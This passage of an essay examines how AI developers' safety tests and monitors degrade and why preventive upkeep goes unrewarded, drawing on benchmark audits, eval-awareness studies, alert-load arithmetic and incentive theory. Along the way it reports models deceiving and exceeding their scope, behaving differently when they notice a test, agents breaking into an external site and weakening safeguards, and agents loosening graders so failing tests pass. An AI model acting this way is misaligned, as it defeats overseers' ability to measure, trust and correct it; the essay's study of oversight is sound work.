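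More recently, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

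The tests found the model's faults, and OpenAI cancelled the launch when it could have tried to patch the model in a few weeks. By the standards of Repenning and colleagues, the cancellation still came late, because the company had already trained the model and was about to launch it. The cancellation gave staff time for early work if they went back to preparing later models, but it was closer to a postponement if they had to repair the same faults under a new deadline.

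Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks came at a better point, before the main training of its next model had begun. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary. Firefighting usually takes people away from preparation, but the November staff transfers added people to it. Still, the delay will provide lasting relief only if later launches move too. If the model after next keeps its original date, staff will have to do the same work in less time.

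The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers this a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks more highly of another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic kept this up as AI progress accelerated, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by an estimated two weeks or so, based on the group's model.

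These estimates measure how much time the world gains before dangerous systems arrive, not how much preparation Anthropic's staff can do in six weeks. The delay could do almost nothing to postpone those systems and still give staff useful time to prepare. If Lifland is right, it also set Anthropic's research back very little.

It may have cost more commercially, since rivals can launch in the meantime. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei argued in September that investing in prevention isn't enough unless capabilities also advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up. His argument resembles the one for lower utilisation, but a company that leaves capacity unused has to trust that its competitors won't take advantage.

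### Adding staff and AI agents

The simulated company has a fixed number of people. An AI developer can transfer a hundred engineers within weeks, and it can start more AI agents almost at once if it has the computing power. That might be enough to avoid the outcome in the simulation.

A team needs less extra help when the help comes early. After a 25% overload, the invented team needs just over 25 extra hours to stay above its tipping point if help arrives the same year, about 63 if it arrives a year later, and 125 if it arrives two years later. A developer that notices the problem early and responds within weeks could survive a shock that would ruin a manufacturer.

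Agents could also remove the tipping point by making late repairs quick. If an engineer can make up for an hour of skipped preparation with half an hour of work later, one bad release does no lasting damage. This is plausible for broken code but less so for a model that has learned to deceive. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that some faults still take a lot of work to fix at the end.

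New help also creates work. Engineers who transfer have to learn the job from people who are already busy. Someone has to set up the agents, decide what they may access and check what they produce. The warning about new tools applies here, because the team has to do this work when it has the least time to spare. Even if the help works, managers may use it to schedule more releases. A developer that doubles both its capacity and its workload has the same utilisation as before, so it is no further from its tipping point.

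Nobody has measured the tipping point of any AI developer. Repenning and colleagues found it hard to locate exactly even in product development, where they had years of access, and relied on symptoms of overload instead. At one organisation, engineers described colleagues working round the clock and a lot of illness, and one guessed that perhaps 15% of the original staff were left after five years. To find an AI developer's tipping point, a researcher would need to know, for several consecutive releases, how much of the planned early work was complete before the model's training began and how many hours went into late repairs. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that cancels a launch has time to spare or has run out of it.

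## How safety tests and monitors go out of date

Safety tests and monitors can get worse even when nobody touches them, because the models they measure and the tools those models use keep changing. This drift probably accounts for much of the monthly erosion in the test team's worked example.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a bug report and the unfixed code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. This measures coding skill rather than safe behaviour, but OpenAI tracks that skill under its Preparedness Framework. The company repaired the test once and later retired it.

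OpenAI began repairing SWE-bench, an academic test, when it adopted the test for the framework. Staff noticed that some agents were failing because problems were badly set up, as one of them recalls in Web Directions' *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. Eighteen months later it stopped reporting scores on the repaired version and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

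### Top scores, faulty grading and leaked answers

Once models get nearly everything right, a test has little room left to show improvement, though it can still reveal a decline. StrongReject measures whether a model stays safe when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around its safeguards. OpenAI reported a score of 0.967 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.933 for its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex. This small drop in score means that the share of unsafe answers doubled, from 3.3% to 6.7%. OpenAI considered this acceptable because it did not expect people to use the newer model for conversation.

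Faulty problems can keep the highest achievable score on a benchmark well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were limiting it. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged.

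They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, so the best model, at 80.9%, may have had almost no room left to improve its score.

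Some models solved faulty problems anyway, because the answers had leaked into their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an option that the problem description didn't name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the option from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

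Faulty grading makes a model look weaker than it is, while leaked answers make it look stronger. When a test measures a dangerous skill, underestimating the model is the worse error, because a company might release a model that it wrongly believes lacks the skill. No one can count on the two errors cancelling out, because each new model is trained on different data.

OpenAI sampled problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. The sampling also made the audit poor at finding the opposite fault, a test that accepts wrong answers. This fault matters most in a test of safe behaviour, because a model that misbehaved would pass. To find it, someone has to read transcripts with good scores, and nobody has an obvious reason to do that.

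The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that once a benchmark becomes popular, people are less likely to examine its underlying data. Developers across the industry reported SWE-bench Verified scores for a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit.

### Changing software and models that notice the test

An evaluation's results also depend on the software used to run it. The research group Epoch AI runs the same benchmark on its own computers and has been able to validate only 484 of the 500 problems there, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. In February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the program through which a model reads files and runs commands. If a new model scores higher after such an upgrade, the model or the scaffold could be the cause. Someone has to rerun older models on the new setup to find out, which takes computing power the company could use for something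 else.

Some of the original SWE-bench tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or the version of the Python programming language. Tests can break this way even when everyone is careful. For example, an engineer who updates a server for good security reasons may break a test that another team wrote two years earlier.

The way people use models changes too. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not bring out the same failures as current private use, or may bring them out less often. It checked this by having five recent models write new replies to roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and comparing the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with its best estimates for real use. A developer that relies on an old collection would need to repeat this comparison periodically.

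Models can also recognise that they are taking a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He also said that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness, and less when they added it. This suggests that tests make models look safer than they are.

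More recent evidence points the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied behaved worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. The tasks were long, and in each one an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

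The two findings are compatible if a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is measuring. A model that correctly suspects a test of honesty may behave better than usual, while one that thinks the test is about finishing the job at any cost may ignore a warning. So a developer can't measure the gap between behavior in tests and in normal use once and subtract it from every later score. OpenAI has started to track this gap directly. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) also includes simulated deployment and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests.

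### What it costs to keep evaluations current

Some of the few published figures on this labour are for SWE-bench Verified, a single test kept in service for eighteen months by a repair in 2024 and an audit in 2026. The repair took 5,097 reviews, three for each of 1,699 problems, and the audit took at least 828 more, plus the rechecking. OpenAI does not give the hours, but if each review took half an hour, which is a guess, the repair alone needed about 2,550 hours, or 64 weeks of full-time work for one engineer, and the audit another ten weeks.

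OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement because OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. For the longer term, it wants tests that experts write privately, such as GDPval, in which trained reviewers also grade the answers. It calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

If a developer keeps a test secret to stop leaks, its own staff have to find all the faults. Epoch AI and others could examine SWE-bench Verified because anyone could download it.

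### Gaps in what monitors cover

Some activity never reaches monitors, a problem that evaluations mostly avoid. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raises a flag within 30 minutes, according to AINews, and reads the agents' reasoning and tool use as well as their answers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of traffic remained unmonitored, mainly in custom-built or local setups. That is very good coverage, though 0.1% of tens of millions of sessions would still be tens of thousands.

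New tools often begin as somebody's custom setup, so a monitoring gap that the company closes can open somewhere else a month later. Anthropic's unmonitored helper agents are an example. To keep coverage high, a company has to maintain a list of every way staff run models and check it against what they actually run.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, while some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when the company uses the model internally. Even a perfect test of the finished model would not show whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It stands to benefit from this proposal because it is moving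 into that business, but its point about timing still holds.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the automated layers that the company had put in front of its human responders by October 2026. The first layer consists of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It is followed by a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation. More layers should leave people with less to read, but each one needs upkeep. For example, a probe trained on one model's internal activity will generally need retraining for the next model.

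It is harder to measure how much a monitor misses than how much it covers. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitors miss on real traffic without more targeted testing. The company now tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, a method related to the seeded tests used in other industries.

### How many people the alerts need

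Suppose the coverage is complete. Someone still has to read the alerts, and the number of alerts depends mostly on how often the monitor flags harmless sessions:

alerts = real problems caught + false-alarm rate × harmless sessions

reviewer hours = alerts × minutes per alert ÷ 60

This example uses an invented company with a million agent sessions a week, 20 of which contain a real problem. Its monitor catches 80% of these, or 16. Each alert takes 15 minutes to review, and a reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on alerts. In the rows with two million sessions, the number of real problems also doubles, to 40.

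| Sessions a week | False-alarm rate | Alerts a week | Review hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01% | 116 | 29 | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 0.05% | 516 | 129 | 4.3 |
| 2 million | 0.01% | 232 | 58 | 1.9 |
| 2 million | 0.05% | 1,032 | 258 | 8.6 |

The company needs one reviewer at the false-alarm rate in the first row and nearly nine at the rate in the last, though both rates sound negligible. The rate can rise without anyone making a mistake. For instance, a new agent might delete temporary files as a normal part of its job, and a monitor set up for older agents would flag it every time. The company may also replace the monitoring model, and the new one may flag harmless actions more often.

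If the company in the last row still has only one reviewer, that person reviews 120 of the 1,032 alerts. If those are chosen at random, they would include about four of the 40 real problems. In the first row, the same reviewer found 16 of the 20 real problems. The monitor is as good at catching problems as before, so a report on the monitor alone would show no decline.

The reviewer could instead read every alert in under two minutes, or the company could make the monitor less sensitive and miss more real problems. Fatigue probably makes fast reading less accurate. One alert in seven is real in the first row, but only one in 32 is real in the last, and a reviewer who has just closed thirty false alarms may well expect the next to be false too. This may be why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments, although the company's account doesn't establish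 the cause.

Alert fatigue was unlikely to be a serious problem at OpenAI at the time. At 15 minutes each, its roughly 46 alerts a week would take one person less than 12 hours, and according to LLMBase, two teams shared the investigations. But the monitor may have flagged too little, and OpenAI could not measure how many problems it missed well enough to rule that out.

### Whether AI agents can do the upkeep

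Much of this work looks suitable for AI agents, since it is repetitive and there is a lot of it. They already did some of it in the SWE-bench audit, where GPT-5 asked the questions about leaked answers and another model judged the replies, while people reviewed the grading faults.

The best figures on how well agents do such work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that part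 of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

Safety upkeep isn't quite the same as either kind of task. Monitoring resembles watching a training run, but a deceptive agent is harder to recognise than a crashed job. Repairing a test environment is probably closer to the coding work.

Whether an agent saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a team has 100 repairs that would take a person two hours each, 200 hours in all, and that checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. With a 79% success rate, the team spends 33 hours checking and 42 hours redoing the failures. That is 75 hours, a saving of more than 60%. With a 25% success rate, it spends 33 hours checking and 150 redoing, and saves only 8%. In general, the agent saves time if

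checking time < success rate × time to do the task by hand.

For a two-hour task, this allows about 95 minutes of checking at 79% but only 30 minutes at 25%. The calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure, which is optimistic for safety tests because a broken test and a well-behaved model can produce the same score.

Agents have done better at research that has a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and checked its scores on three to five benchmarks. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and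 they also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day. This excludes the cost of the hardware used to train the models.

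Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find.

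That division leaves people to maintain the benchmarks and makes this work more important. An agent that tries 150 methods against a faulty benchmark is quite likely to find one that exploits the fault. The researchers guarded against this by validating every benchmark extensively, keeping one hidden, and having another model check the agents' code for cheating. When agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. So cheap automated research may increase how much work a developer must do to maintain its evaluations.

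Judging what is worth doing is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given confident verdicts. They estimate that researchers agree with one another 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' verdicts on 60% of the pairs (about 55). Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well about one time in 25.

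A reader of *TASTE* reasonably objected that both the humans and the model might do better with more effort, since the humans spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used little reasoning and no web search. Research proposals also differ from test repairs, but deciding which test to retire, or what a new one should measure, calls for a similar kind of judgement.

### What happens to the time saved

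Even if agents make upkeep much faster, the defences improve only if the company spends some of the saved time on them. The hypothetical test team from earlier needed 10 hours of upkeep per person each week to keep its process capability steady. If agents double what an hour of upkeep achieves, 5 hours are enough. If a manager moves the other 5 hours to production, weekly output rises from 30 to 35, but the tests stay in the same condition.

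If the company also uses agents to release models faster, and erosion doubles as a result, the team will need 10 hours again. If it still gets only 5 because the manager has moved the saved hours to production, its process capability will gradually fall to half the original level and its output will eventually fall to 17.5.

OpenAI's figures show an encouraging 77% rise in safety and alignment work, measured in workweeks, between January and September 2026. This was the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The increase therefore came from managers' decisions, and the figures don't show that time saved by agents goes to safety without such decisions. They also don't show how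 much of the increase went to maintaining existing tests and monitors.

Some of the saved time has to go to checking the agents. People can let an agent restart a dead server and check a sample of its repairs later. Changes to how a test is scored need closer review, because an agent could make a failing test pass by loosening the grader, which would look like a successful repair. Changes to monitors need the most care, since agents may be maintaining the same monitors that are used on them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A person should therefore approve every change to a monitor before it takes effect, which will take more hours as agents propose more changes.

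## Why harm that was prevented earns no credit

People who maintain tests and monitors can rarely point to an accident they prevented. Their work goes unrewarded for three reasons. A year without accidents is weak evidence that prevention worked, and an employer can't easily reward work it can't measure. People also tend to judge a decision by its result even when the result was luck, and this is the only one of the three problems that a fairer boss would fix.

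### What a clean year proves

Imagine an AI developer that has one serious incident a year on average and starts a programme that halves the rate. Statisticians usually describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If incidents arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of exactly k incidents in T years is

P(k) = (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!

A clean record means k is zero, so the formula reduces to e^(−λT). The probability of a clean year is therefore e^(−0.5), or 61%, with the programme and e^(−1), or 37%, without it.

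Suppose a manager starts out thinking the programme is equally likely to halve the rate or do nothing. After a clean year, the manager should multiply the odds that it halves the rate by 61/37, or about 1.65, which raises the probability from 50% to 62%. Even though a clean year is the best possible result, the manager learns very little from it about whether the programme works.

Each further clean year multiplies the odds by 1.65, so it takes about six in a row to reach 20 to 1. But even a programme that works has only a 5% chance of six clean years in a row. Usually there will be at least one incident in that time, and each one halves the odds, because incidents are twice as frequent without the programme. When incidents are included, it takes about twenty years on average to reach 20-to-1 odds that a working programme works.

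Rarer harms are much worse in this respect. In every row of this table, the programme halves the rate.

| Incidents without the programme | Chance of a clean year with it | Chance without it | Belief after one clean year, from 50% | Clean years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a year | 14% | 2% | 88% | 1.5 |
| 1 a year | 61% | 37% | 62% | 6 |
| 1 in 10 years | 95% | 90% | 51% | 60 |
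| 1 in 100 years | 99.5% | 99% | 50.1% | 600 |

The difficulty mostly disappears for small, frequent problems. If a repair halved the 46 or so weekly alerts from OpenAI's monitor, staff would notice within a few weeks. They would still have to check that the monitor hadn't just become worse at catching problems.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the manager knows what the incident rate would have been without the programme. Nobody knows this at an AI developer that replaces its models every few months, and such a company will probably never collect six comparable years. If the new model is inherently safer and would have caused only one incident every two years anyway, a useless programme produces the same record as an effective one did on the old model. The manager cannot tell them apart, however many clean years pass. Conversely, if a more capable model doubles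 the underlying rate, a programme that halves it leaves the company with one incident a year, as before, and the manager may conclude that the money was wasted.

### Paying for work that nobody can measure

An employer could accept all this and still want to pay people for prevention. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why that is hard. Employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. The paper's explanation is that most jobs contain several tasks, and rewarding one also changes how much attention the others get.

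Take an engineer who does both product work, which the company can measure, and upkeep, which it can't. The model uses these symbols:

- t₁ and t₂ are the engineer's effort on product work and on upkeep.
- B(t₁, t₂) is the value of that effort to the employer, and C(t₁, t₂) is its personal cost to the engineer.
- x is measured performance, which equals effort plus a random error. The error in measuring task i has variance σᵢ².
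- The wage is αx + β, where α is the reward per unit of measured performance and β is fixed pay. With several tasks, α is a list of rewards, one for each.
- r is the engineer's dislike of risk.

Subscripts on B and C stand for derivatives. B₁ is the value of an extra unit of product work, and C₁₂ is how much harder that extra unit makes additional upkeep.

The engineer chooses efforts to suit himself, given the contract. The best contract maximises the joint surplus, which is the value of the work minus its cost to the engineer and a charge for the risk that he bears:

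B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the measurement errors. When the engineer does some of every task, the solution is

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹ B′

where I is the identity matrix, [Cᵢⱼ] is the matrix of second derivatives of C, and B′ lists the marginal values B₁, B₂ and so on. If the tasks do not interfere with each other and the errors are independent, this reduces to αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + rCᵢᵢσᵢ²). The employer then pays for each task at something below its value, and pays less if the measure is noisy, if the engineer dislikes risk, or if his effort responds little to money.

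If nobody can measure upkeep at all, σ₂² is infinite and the best direct reward for upkeep is zero, since any payment would depend on noise. The best reward for product work becomes

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

With no reward for upkeep, the engineer does it only until a little more would start to feel like a burden. Each extra unit of product work brings him to that point sooner, so he cuts upkeep by C₁₂/C₂₂. The numerator of the formula is therefore the value of extra product work minus the value of the upkeep it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further if the measure of product work is noisy.

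In the invented example below, product work and upkeep are equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1), and C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1. In the noisy column, rσ₁² = 1.

| Upkeep lost per extra unit of product work | Best reward, exact measure | Best reward, noisy measure |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (product work makes upkeep easier) | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the bottom row, the company can measure product work perfectly but should still pay only a fifth of what that work is worth, so the engineer has weak incentives for both tasks. If upkeep were worth one and a half times as much as product work, the best reward in that row would be −0.2, a penalty for doing more product work.

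The effect is strongest when the engineer has no preference between tasks, because any reward for product work, however small, then moves all his effort there. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a client can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and the work is worthless if he takes none. The best contract is a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. A fixed wage gives the builder no reason to prefer speed to care, so he is willing to divide his time as the client asks.

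The same reasoning applies to equipment maintenance, since workers on piece rates may neglect the machines they use. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. A franchisee who lets the restaurant run down bears the loss. They also cite research on electronics firms, which found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales. Both patterns fit the theory, though neither directly shows people dropping unmeasured work.

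If the theory is right, the mistake is to offer large rewards for launches to people who are also responsible for upkeep. Paying no bonus for upkeep may be reasonable. Weakening the launch rewards reduces output somewhat, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is often better to split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. The first person then has no upkeep to neglect, but a manager facing a launch deadline can still pull the second person away from upkeep.

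The model best describes commissions and piece rates over a month or a year, as its inventors acknowledge. Promotion at an AI developer is a vaguer reward, and designing pay involves questions that one formula can't answer.

### Judging decisions by their results

Instead of using a formula, a contract can rely on a manager to judge whether someone's decision was sensible, but people are rather bad at judging this once they know what happened next.

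Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a series of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew. On average, they rated the decision 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, even though they had shown the bias too.

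The experiment had only twenty students, and each rated both versions of every case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered study, repeated it online with 692 people, none of whom rated both versions of a case, and again found that outcomes changed the ratings.

In another of the original experiments, students said whether they would let a classmate choose card gambles for them. The classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had made the better decision, because leaving an unknown deck makes more sense after a loss than after a win.

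At the developer with one serious incident a year, a manager who cancels the prevention programme saves money and still has a 37% chance of a clean year, while a manager who keeps it pays for the programme and still has a 39% chance of at least one incident. Anyone who judges the two by results will quite often promote the wrong one. With harms that occur once a decade, cancelling the programme looks like a good decision nine years out of ten.

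Considering the outcome can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey note that if a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. A board that understands little about sandboxes is therefore right to become more suspicious after an escape. The bias is giving the result extra weight when the judge already knows the facts behind the decision.

In one experiment, people judged a man's decision to take a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated it 9.3 when told that the gamble would have paid off and 15.1 when told that it would have paid nothing. So people do give more credit for caution when they can see what it avoided, but they seldom can with preventive safety work.

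### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, should supply some of that missing information. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager similarly to the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager who failed, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

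In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same failure data and gave one group an additional paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

An article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, explains that most people have never had a serious accident, so in their experience nothing would have happened without the precautions. To them, a near miss looks like a false alarm. But a near miss that people see as a lucky escape can make them more careful, so the way a company describes an event may matter a good deal. Anthropic found no concerning misuse in its contractors' unfiltered transcripts, and someone could read this as a lucky escape or as proof that the filters were never needed there.

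### What voters reward

Politicians face a similar problem with floods and earthquakes, and the record is long enough to measure it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for fixed differences between counties and for national swings. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes.

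Each dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 over the longer run. The $7 estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error that gives a range of roughly $1.60 to $13. Both figures are also averages, so the next project might do less good than the typical one. Even so, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a split that would be hard to defend on any of these estimates.

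However, voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris. This suggests that they may care less about whether help comes before or after a disaster than about whether they personally receive something. The situation is roughly similar at an AI developer, where an engineer who rescues one team's launch earns that team's gratitude, while one who keeps a monitor working helps everybody a little.

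Later research suggests that voters do want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

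People may be wiser in surveys than in voting booths, so Gilens and colleagues looked at state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters had approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of similar referendums in general. Only eleven were on preparedness, so the difference means little, but voters clearly don't reject prevention when asked about it directly.

The two studies can both be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. The surveys told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas in a real election the news covers relief but not levee repairs. Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward even the largest preparedness projects, which counts somewhat against this explanation, though they had no data on news coverage. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.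 Managers could make the same mistake about their own bosses. If so, staff could fix part of the problem just by telling senior people what preventive work they had done and what it was for.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Publicity doesn't guarantee credit for preventive work, as the Y2K repairs, the best-known example in computing, showed. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might take 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing the affected programs. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the threat had been exaggerated.

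The engineers had good reasons for the first view. They had found real faults in testing, and some faults they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had started late or spent less and also had few serious failures. This is the right kind of evidence because it suggests what happens without the programme, but the comparison is imperfect. Countries that started late often depended less on old custom-written software, and they could use repaired products and methods that others had already paid for.

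Both sides can be partly right. Repairing a bank's payment system may have prevented chaos while checking an office printer prevented nothing. Asking whether the whole programme was worthwhile hides this difference. Waiting for a fault and then fixing it would have been cheaper for some systems and reckless for others.

The Y2K date problem was unusually easy to investigate because engineers could set the clock forward on a copy of an unrepaired system and watch what happened. A list of the failures found this way is much better evidence of prevented harm than an uneventful New Year's Day. Most hazards at an AI developer cannot be tested this way, though staff can sometimes run a seeded test, in which they plant a harmless problem to see whether a defence catches it.

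### When prevention really is useless

A year without serious incidents is weak evidence that a safety team's work is effective, though the team may cite it in good faith. If serious incidents occur once a decade, a programme that does nothing will still have a clean year 90% of the time. This makes it as hard to defend useful work as to cut useless work.

People can prefer useless precautions to none. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false positive in 20% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 such women, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test positive, as would 190 of the 950 without it. A positive result would raise her chance of cancer to only 40 in 230, or 17%. The X-ray has costs and risks, and no result could change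 her treatment.

On a scale from −30 to 30, 41 students rated the decision to order this test 16.8 on average if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. They rated the correct decision, to skip the test, −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. So prevention does sometimes earn credit, and a visible precaution may earn it without doing any good. An AI developer that wants to look careful could add a pre-release test whose result would never delay a release, while nobody repairs the tests that might delay one.

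Healy and Malhotra found something similar in government spending. Programmes to improve disaster response, such as training for emergency crews, had no measurable effect on later damage, unlike other preparedness spending. The training may still have been useful, because figures for property and crop damage leave out lives saved. But the finding does show that preparedness spending can vary a great deal in what it achieves.

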